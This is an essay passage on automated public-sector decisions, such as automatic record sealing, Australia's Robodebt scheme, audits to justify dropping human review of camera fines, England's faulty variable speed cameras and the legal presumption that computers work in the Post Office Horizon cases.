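Several American states now clear some old criminal records without waiting for an application. Pennsylvania, which passed the first such law in 2018, seals certain records after a number of years without a new conviction. Every month the court administration sends the state police a list of eligible records. The police have 30 days to report any that don't qualify, and the courts then order the rest sealed. The police and courts can still see a sealed record, but most employers can't.

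The case for clearing criminal records automatically is strong because so few eligible people apply, and a judge can't help those who don't. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that under Michigan's older system, only 6.5% of eligible people had their records cleared within five years of qualifying.

Record clearing meets three of the conditions: it has a rule, legal authority and, usually, observable facts. Old data is the weak point. If a database doesn't show how a 1994 arrest ended, a program designed to be cautious will leave the record open, and the person arrested may never find out why. So someone needs to review uncertain cases here too, even though the decision is favourable. People also need to be told when their record is sealed, or they may keep telling employers about it.

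Clearing a record by mistake could hide a relevant conviction from an employer. Pennsylvania lets prosecutors ask a court to undo an order that didn't meet the legal requirements, so these mistakes are usually reversible. There is no payment to suspend during an objection, and a wrongly cleared person is unlikely to complain. The conditions for surcharges and objections therefore matter much less than they do for fines, while sampling and accurate records matter more.

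A program can also correctly apply a bad rule. Pennsylvania's automatic record sealing at first excluded people who still owed court fines or costs, which kept poorer people's records open. An officer checking each record under that law would have excluded the same people. The legislature changed the rule in 2020.

### Robodebt: a debt calculated from an average

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a fixed rule to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the software often had only a yearly total from the tax office. It divided this total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

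Suppose Kim earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software averaged her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which came to A$1,000 each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Kim had to correct this herself, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't answer or couldn't find them, the government could treat the average as fact and demand repayment, often with a 10% recovery fee. In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people.

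The scheme met only one of the conditions, having a fixed rule. The data didn't include fortnightly income, averaging income had no proper legal basis, and the software issued debts in uncertain cases instead of sending them to a person. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law. A royal commission later found serious failures by ministers and senior officials, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme had done so in time.

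An officer who saw only Kim's yearly income and the calculated average could easily have approved the debt. Kim needed someone to ask her employer for the payslips. Staff had often made such enquiries before the government automated the process.

People also have to prove a computer wrong under the Dutch insurance check, but the register directly shows that no insurance policy was recorded for the car on that day, and the keeper can usually get proof from the insurer. Robodebt had no direct evidence of what Kim earned in a particular fortnight, and the proof could be hard to find. It is much fairer to ask someone to respond to a computer's finding if the data directly support it and the missing document is easy to get.

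### Where should the human effort go?

Robodebt could support the case for more human review or for never starting a badly designed scheme. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, favours placing the main safeguard before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could use the system only after approval.

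Of the 41 policies Green studied, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which encourages an agency to add a person to the process and keep using the system. If the system then makes a mistake, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who clicked "approve".

The Dutch parking fines support this argument. Reviewers approved every fine, but many had no way to learn whether a driver was unloading. An approval process before the scan cars were deployed could have exposed this problem. However, camera reviewers in Australia catch many errors, so an agency shouldn't assume that all human review fails based on evidence that people oversee risk scores poorly.

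Green opposes replacing human oversight with autonomous algorithms. Under his proposal, the lack of a good reviewer could be a reason to reject a system. Public approval wouldn't guarantee a good decision, since a popular system could still treat a minority badly. Canada already requires departments to publish their assessments and, from Level II upwards, an expert review or a summary of it, but it doesn't require the public to approve the system.

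Liberty, a British civil liberties group, puts more emphasis on personal responsibility. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a "named, accountable human" behind every AI-assisted police decision. It also calls for independent testing before use, a traceable record of how each decision was made and a right to challenge it. With a named officer, the affected person knows whom to hold responsible, and an officer whose name is on a decision has a reason to look more carefully.

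This demand fits prior review best, but its wording doesn't require the named person to approve each decision in advance. A senior official could answer for all the fines from one system. Supporters of Liberty's position might reasonably find that too distant, because the official would know nothing about an individual driver. If only the officer who approved the fine is named, that person may have no power over the threshold, the data or the number of cases in the queue. Agencies that keep a reviewer could name both the senior official and the officer.

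Administrators worry instead that checking every case uses up attention people need elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that human review can't keep up with automated decisions or make up for the problems automation misses. Its example is online content moderation, but courts and police forces also have large queues.

Suppose an agency spends ten seconds checking each of 100,000 clear speeding fines, or about 278 hours in total. In the same time, its staff could spend 15 minutes on each of about 1,100 objections, long enough to call a driver or request a document. If the quick check almost never changes a fine, reviewing objections is probably a better use of staff time.

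The argument is weaker for face recognition, where London's officers have few alerts to check, and for cameras whose reviewers reject most flags. It also assumes the agency will keep the staff who do the checking. If it drops the check and cuts their jobs, drivers lose the review without getting better answers to their objections. A legislature could prevent this by setting a deadline for answering objections and requiring the agency to keep enough staff to meet it.

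## What an audit would have to show

An audit could justify ending prior review for one type of fine if it showed that wrong fines were rarer than a limit set in advance and no more common than when officers check every case. If the limit is one wrong fine in 1,000, the agency would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen fines and find no errors. If it found any, it would need to check more.

Suppose an Australian state wants to stop having people check fines for holding a phone at the wheel. It could go through five stages:

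1. In shadow running, the software decides real cases without effect, while officers still decide every fine.
2. Two people separately review a random sample of those cases without knowing what the software or the officer decided.
3. The software issues a limited number of fines by itself.
4. Staff keep reviewing random samples of both fined and cleared drivers.
5. Officers go back to checking every fine if the errors exceed a set number.

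No police force or court appears to have published an audit that covers all five.

Lawyers would first need to compare the program with the law, because reviewers who apply the same wrong rule as the software won't notice the mistake. *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* (Bateman and Powles, 2021) proposes a related exercise that scores the law around a system. Its six criteria include whether specific legislation authorises the system, whether people can find out how it works and whether they can contest its results before an independent body. Robodebt scored 8 out of 24, with no points for authorisation or public knowledge. A good score wouldn't show that a system makes few errors, so the state would still need the five stages.

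### Reviewing without the machine's answer

In shadow running, the software and an officer each decide every case. When their decisions differ, someone has to find out which was right. Even when they agree, both may be wrong.

The two reviewers should get a mix of cases in which the software would have fined some drivers and cleared others, because they could guess its decision if every case were a fine. Neither reviewer should see the other's verdict. A third person can settle disagreements. If the facts remain unclear, a fine should count as wrong because the state couldn't have proved the offence.

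Reviewers also need facts that the officer didn't have, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph may both mistake a wallet for a phone. Reviewers could use other frames from the camera, a register of medical exemptions and the driver's own account. For a parking fine like Noor's, an auditor would have to stand near the parked car when the scan car passes, or ask her soon afterwards. Drivers have a reason to lie if the answer could save them money, so auditors should ask for evidence they can check, such as a delivery receipt.

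### How many cases are enough?

If one in 1,000 of a system's fines is wrong, a randomly chosen fine has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and the chance that 3,000 of them are all correct is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. An agency that finds no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000.

More generally, if an audit finds no errors in *n* random cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a series of operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than 30. A stricter version from the University of York allows only a 2.5% chance of finding no errors when the true rate is at the limit. This raises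 the number of error-free cases needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to 3,700.

A few errors don't have to end the audit, but they make it longer:

| Wrong fines found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

To get the figure for two errors, let *x* be the number of errors the agency should expect in its sample. The chance of finding two or fewer is about e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2). That chance is 5% when *x* is about 6.3, and a system that makes one error per 1,000 cases would average 6.3 errors in 6,300 cases.

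The agency should choose the sample size before it starts. If it plans to check 3,000 cases but extends the sample to 4,750 after finding one error and to 6,300 after finding another, a bad system gets three chances to pass. A system that wrongly fines exactly one driver in 1,000 would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A good system may fail an audit that uses the smallest sample. If only one fine in 10,000 is wrong, the system has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases and failing. With 6,300 cases and two errors allowed, the chance of failing drops to about 3%.

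A system that passes the audit can still harm people. Queensland's cameras led to 114,000 fines in 2024, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 114 wrong fines a year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would cut that to about 11, but the agency would have to check 30,000 cases and find no errors to show that the system met it. Statistics can't determine which limit is acceptable, so the legislature should set it before anyone knows the results.

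The audit could also take more staff time than the check it replaces. If two reviewers each need 20 minutes per case, including time to contact the driver, 6,300 cases take 4,200 hours. Having two people check all 114,000 fines for a minute each takes only 3,800 hours. But the required sample hardly grows with the number of fines. For the 8 million traffic fines that Dutch authorities issue each year, the same two-person check would take about 267,000 hours, while the audit would still take about 4,200. The financial case for this audit is therefore much stronger for a large national programme than for a small local one.

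### Are the officers any better?

Software that wrongly fines one driver in 1,000 is an improvement if officers wrongly fine three in 1,000, but not if they wrongly fine one in 10,000. The agency has to measure the software's and the officers' error rates on the same cases. Otherwise it might compare officers who judged dark winter photographs with software that judged clear summer ones.

Suppose the reviewers examine 10,000 cases and find five drivers whom both the officers and the software would have wrongly fined, 25 whom only the officers would have wrongly fined and 10 whom only the software would have. The officers made 30 errors and the software 15. The five shared errors don't help to compare them, so the comparison depends on the other 35, which split 25 to 10. If the officers and the software were equally likely to fine a driver wrongly, chance would produce a split at least this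 uneven less than 2% of the time.

The 3/*n* rule isn't suitable for this comparison because it gives a pessimistic limit rather than a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using it to compare two options can lead to incoherent assessments. An agency that compared the software's upper limit with the officers' average error rate would make the software look worse than it is.

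The agency would also have to count missed offences, since officers who reject every doubtful photograph issue few wrongful fines. If the software makes fewer errors of both kinds, the case for dropping the officers' check is strong. If it wrongly fines fewer people but misses more offenders, someone has to decide how to weigh one kind of error against the other.

### A sample for every group

A low average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose lorry drivers receive 5% of the 114,000 fines, and 1% of theirs are wrong because the camera has a poor view into the cab. That makes 57 wrong fines. If the error rate for everyone else is one in 5,000, they receive about 22 wrong fines. The overall error rate is then about 0.07%, which meets the limit, although a lorry driver's fine is 50 times as likely to be wrong as anyone else's.

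A random sample of 3,000 fines would contain about 150 for lorry drivers. If all 150 were correct, the upper limit on that group's error rate would still be 3/150, or one in 50. To apply the same standard to lorry drivers, the agency would need 3,000 of their fines. It would also need separate samples for other groups it had reason to worry about, such as drivers photographed at night or people with darker skin.

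Warren and colleagues recommend tracking performance across demographic groups for as long as a system is in use. They also advise agencies not to expand the use of risk assessment tools until reliable audits and ways to seek redress are in place. A traffic camera doesn't record a driver's ethnicity, so the agency might have to ask the drivers in its sample to volunteer it. Some would refuse, and the results could be misleading if the error rate for those drivers differed from the rate for those who answered.

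Testing many groups also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the software's error rate is exactly one in 1,000 in each of ten groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will pass this way. Larger samples reduce this risk. If a group has too few cases, the agency can keep having an officer check that group's cases.

### Planted cases

Clara, the hypothetical officer who never overrules her machine, might be careful or might be clicking "approve" without looking. The agency can find out by slipping cases it knows are wrong into her queue, such as photographs of people holding wallets. If she catches 57 of 60, she is checking, but if she catches only 10, her approval adds little protection.

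We can't answer this question from officers' agreement rates, because the judges in Dane County often matched recommendations they hadn't seen. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how police officers in Durham, England, often followed the recommendations of a tool introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it operated autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Planted cases would show whether that advice applied to Clara's office.

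The agency should also test the auditors with planted errors. If they detect only 80% of these, finding no errors in 3,000 cases establishes an upper limit of one wrong fine in 800. The agency would need 3,750 such cases to restore the limit of one in 1,000. This correction works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Reviewers who are good at spotting wallets may still miss a driver with a medical exemption.

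Staff should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones, and the computer must block any planted case from becoming a fine. Planted cases should be rare. If Clara usually sees one error a month and suddenly sees five a day, she will probably start looking harder.

If officers catch most of the planted errors, ending their review would remove a real protection. If they catch very few even after training, drivers would lose little without the review, and keeping it could give them a false sense of security.

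### A limited start

Shadow running can't test what happens once fines are sent. The software may judge the photograph correctly but send the fine to an old address, or drivers may not understand how to object. The state would therefore let the software issue perhaps 5,000 fines, at a few camera sites and only above a strict threshold. Drivers wouldn't have to pay while an objection was open.

During this stage, a computer could randomly send half of the eligible cases to an officer, and the software would decide the rest alone. The two groups of drivers would be similar, so a difference in the number of wrong fines would probably come from the officer's check. Auditors would keep reviewing random cases from both halves.

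This stage should include unusual cases, such as a driver holding a medical device. The agency can't rely on the software to pass them to an officer. As the EDPS explains, a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on anyway unless its designers gave it a way to hand over the case.

The state also has to sample drivers whom the software cleared. It can check the photographs of both cleared and fined drivers, whereas a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But it needs a much larger sample of cleared cases than of fined ones. Queensland's software cleared more than 205 million assessments in 2024. If it missed an offence in one of every 1,000, it would have missed about 205,000, more than the number of fines. Staff could review a random selection within hours and then delete the images to limit the intrusion on drivers' privacy.

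### Why successful appeals undercount errors

Low appeal rates, which agencies often cite because they already have the figures, don't show that few decisions are wrong. Some people with a good case never object, as with German payment orders and Dutch parking fines. The number of wrong fines that appeals reveal is the true number multiplied by the share of wrongly fined drivers who object and the share of those objectors who win.

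If one in six of the 114 wrongly fined drivers objected and 60% of those objections succeeded, roughly the Dutch rates for all parking fines, the agency would cancel about 11 fines. It might report an error rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Wrongly fined drivers probably object more often than others, so the gap could be smaller, but the agency can't know without checking a random sample of fines.

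An agency can also improve its appeal figures by making the form harder to find. Appeals can still warn of problems. Ten appeals about one camera in a week deserve an immediate investigation, even if the monthly sample looks fine. Appeals can also help in the limited start, where drivers in both halves face the same obstacles. If drivers whose cases no officer checked win twice as many appeals as the other half, the agency has a reason to worry.

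### England's motorway cameras

On 15 December 2025, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, disclosed a fault in its variable speed cameras. These cameras enforce limits that change with traffic and appear on electronic signs. According to *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), there was sometimes a slight delay between the signs and the cameras. The company had identified about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, or fewer than two a day.

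Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives the example of a sign that already showed 60 mph while the camera still enforced the previous limit of 40. The fault affected 154 cameras, which recorded more than six million activations over the same period, so fewer than one in 2,200 activations was a known error.

These cameras would have met a limit of one error in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 activations would have contained one or two of the known errors on average, and none about 27% of the time. Auditors would have been much more likely to find the fault if they had taken a separate sample from the seconds after a sign changed. They would also have needed an independent record of what the sign displayed, because the camera was using the wrong speed limit.

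Trans.INFO reports that National Highways identified the fault internally in autumn 2025, at least four years after the first known errors. Drivers' complaints don't seem to have exposed it. A driver who remembered the sign correctly had little evidence to dispute the camera's record.

Toth (2025), in *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers wrongly fined*, links the fault to a software update. National Highways later extended its search for errors back to 2019, when it began upgrading the cameras, according to Vibe 107.6's *Thousands more speeding cases could be overturned due to faulty cameras*. The previous version's record couldn't show that the upgraded cameras worked, so the audit should restart after any update that can affect decisions. It should also restart for fines from a new camera site, since a different angle or a new type of sign can cause errors that the software never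 made elsewhere.

Restarting everything after each small security patch would be excessive and might discourage agencies from installing patches. An agency could instead run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If the results were identical and an independent tester confirmed that the patch couldn't affect decisions, the limited start could continue. Otherwise, the new version would go back to shadow running.

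### Who supplies the numbers?

A contractor that earns money from the cameras has a reason to report few errors. It may do so without lying, for instance by leaving out photographs it considers unfair tests. The Victorian auditors found that the state didn't verify some of the performance figures its contractor reported about itself.

The agency or an outside auditor should draw the sample from a complete log of cases. If the system numbers every case in order, missing numbers will show that someone has removed records. The auditor should also compare the number of automatic decisions in the log with the number of letters printed and payments received. Each record should include the software version, the threshold and the camera site, so that the auditor knows which system made the decision.

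Public bodies can have reasons to hide faults too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that the courts service of England and Wales had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost. An agency that audits itself should give an outside body access to the raw records and publish the results, including failed tests.

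In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby calls for professional accreditation for software developers, IT managers and the people who certify systems. This would help agencies find competent auditors, but a qualified auditor with incomplete data could still reach the wrong conclusion.

### When to bring the officers back

The agency should decide in advance which result would restore prior review. One possible rule is to review 3,000 random fines every quarter and bring the officers back if at least three are wrong. The rule would work like this:

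| True error rate | Errors expected in 3,000 fines | Chance of restoring review that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 58% |
| 1 in 500 | 6 | 94% |
| 1 in 200 | 15 | Over 99.9% |

A good system would occasionally trigger the rule by chance, and one with twice the permitted error rate would sometimes pass a quarterly audit. A stricter rule would catch more bad systems but cause more false alarms. The quarterly samples would take about 8,000 hours a year to review if each reviewer spent 20 minutes on a case, so a smaller agency might prefer to leave the decisions with its officers.

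The agency should stop the automatic fines immediately for some errors, rather than wait for the quarterly count. If an auditor finds that a camera applied the wrong speed limit to one driver, the same fault has probably affected others. The agency should also stop the fines if it can't establish which software version is running or if it misses a quarterly audit.

Police similarly stopped issuing fines from the variable speed cameras on motorways until they could be confident in them, according to Highways News. Highways Magazine reports that National Highways developed a "data check" to prevent further wrong prosecutions. Those affected would get refunds and have points removed from their licences where applicable.

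The public learned about the fault only when a fix was ready. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, said in a ministerial statement that the government hadn't wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement and affect how people drove (Parallel Parliament, *Roads Infrastructure*, 2025). That concern is reasonable, since some drivers might speed if they knew the fines had stopped, but secrecy also leaves wrongly fined drivers without information they could use in court. A rule that triggers automatically would at least stop an agency from issuing more fines while it decides what to tell the public.

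The government has ordered an independent investigation into how long the fault went undetected and whether oversight was adequate. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Motorways* (2026) that National Highways carried out a safety assessment but doesn't routinely publish such assessments. An agency that wants to fine people without prior review should have to publish its audits.

Restoring review also requires people to do it. Two one-minute checks on each of about 9,500 monthly fines would take roughly 317 hours a month. If the state has dismissed everyone who knows how to do this work, it will be tempted to ignore the rule. It could keep a few officers in practice by having them handle objections and the cases below the automatic threshold.

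### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A driver who contests an automatic fine may end up in court, where the judge has to decide how much to trust the computer. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't. In the Post Office scandal, this presumption contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software.

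Branch managers had to use Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. When Horizon showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office often held the manager responsible for the difference. It prosecuted managers for theft and false accounting, although faults in the software could make it show shortfalls that didn't exist. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many of the people convicted went to prison.

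An older law might have made some of these cases harder to prove. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer-produced document only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the present presumption replaced it in 2000.

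Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, defendants are unlikely to get the evidence they need without access to the system. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon records before her trial. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010 and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

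The presumption wasn't the only cause. Some respondents to the ministry's 2025 call for evidence blamed the prosecution's failure to disclose important information more than the computers. But the two problems reinforce each other. A defendant who doesn't know about a fault can't raise it, and a court with no reason to doubt the computer may not order anyone to look for a fault.

On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have removed the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could then have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, had argued for such requirements in its parliamentary briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

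The government opposed the change. In Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), the justice minister Baroness Levitt estimated that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in 90% of criminal cases. She argued that if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, defence lawyers would demand that proof and trials could stop. In many rape and domestic abuse cases, prosecutors need messages from social media companies abroad, which British authorities can't compel to certify their systems. She added that even experts who favoured reform disagreed about how to define computer evidence.

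Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the Post Office managers, pointed out earlier in the debate that other countries had stricter rules and their courts still functioned. In Germany, for example, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. Baroness Chakrabarti, who sponsored the amendment, withdrew it after the minister offered to work on court rules and guidance for prosecutors instead, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

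The ministry has suggested a narrower reform that would apply only to evidence that software generates, and not to material that a device records, such as photographs, text messages and breathalyser readouts. The presumption would still cover a photograph of a driver, but probably not the software's conclusion that the driver was holding a phone. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because many parts of the criminal justice system now use AI models whose outputs are only probabilities.

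Automatic fines are a good place to start because the minister's main objection is much weaker there. The prosecution wouldn't need a new expert for every phone or foreign website, since one audit of a system could support thousands of fines, as long as it covered the right software version, camera site and group of drivers. The law could therefore require an agency that drops prior review to prove that its system is reliable and to give drivers the relevant records. Even then, a low average error rate shouldn't be enough to uphold a fine against a driver whose dashboard camera recorded a sign showing 60.
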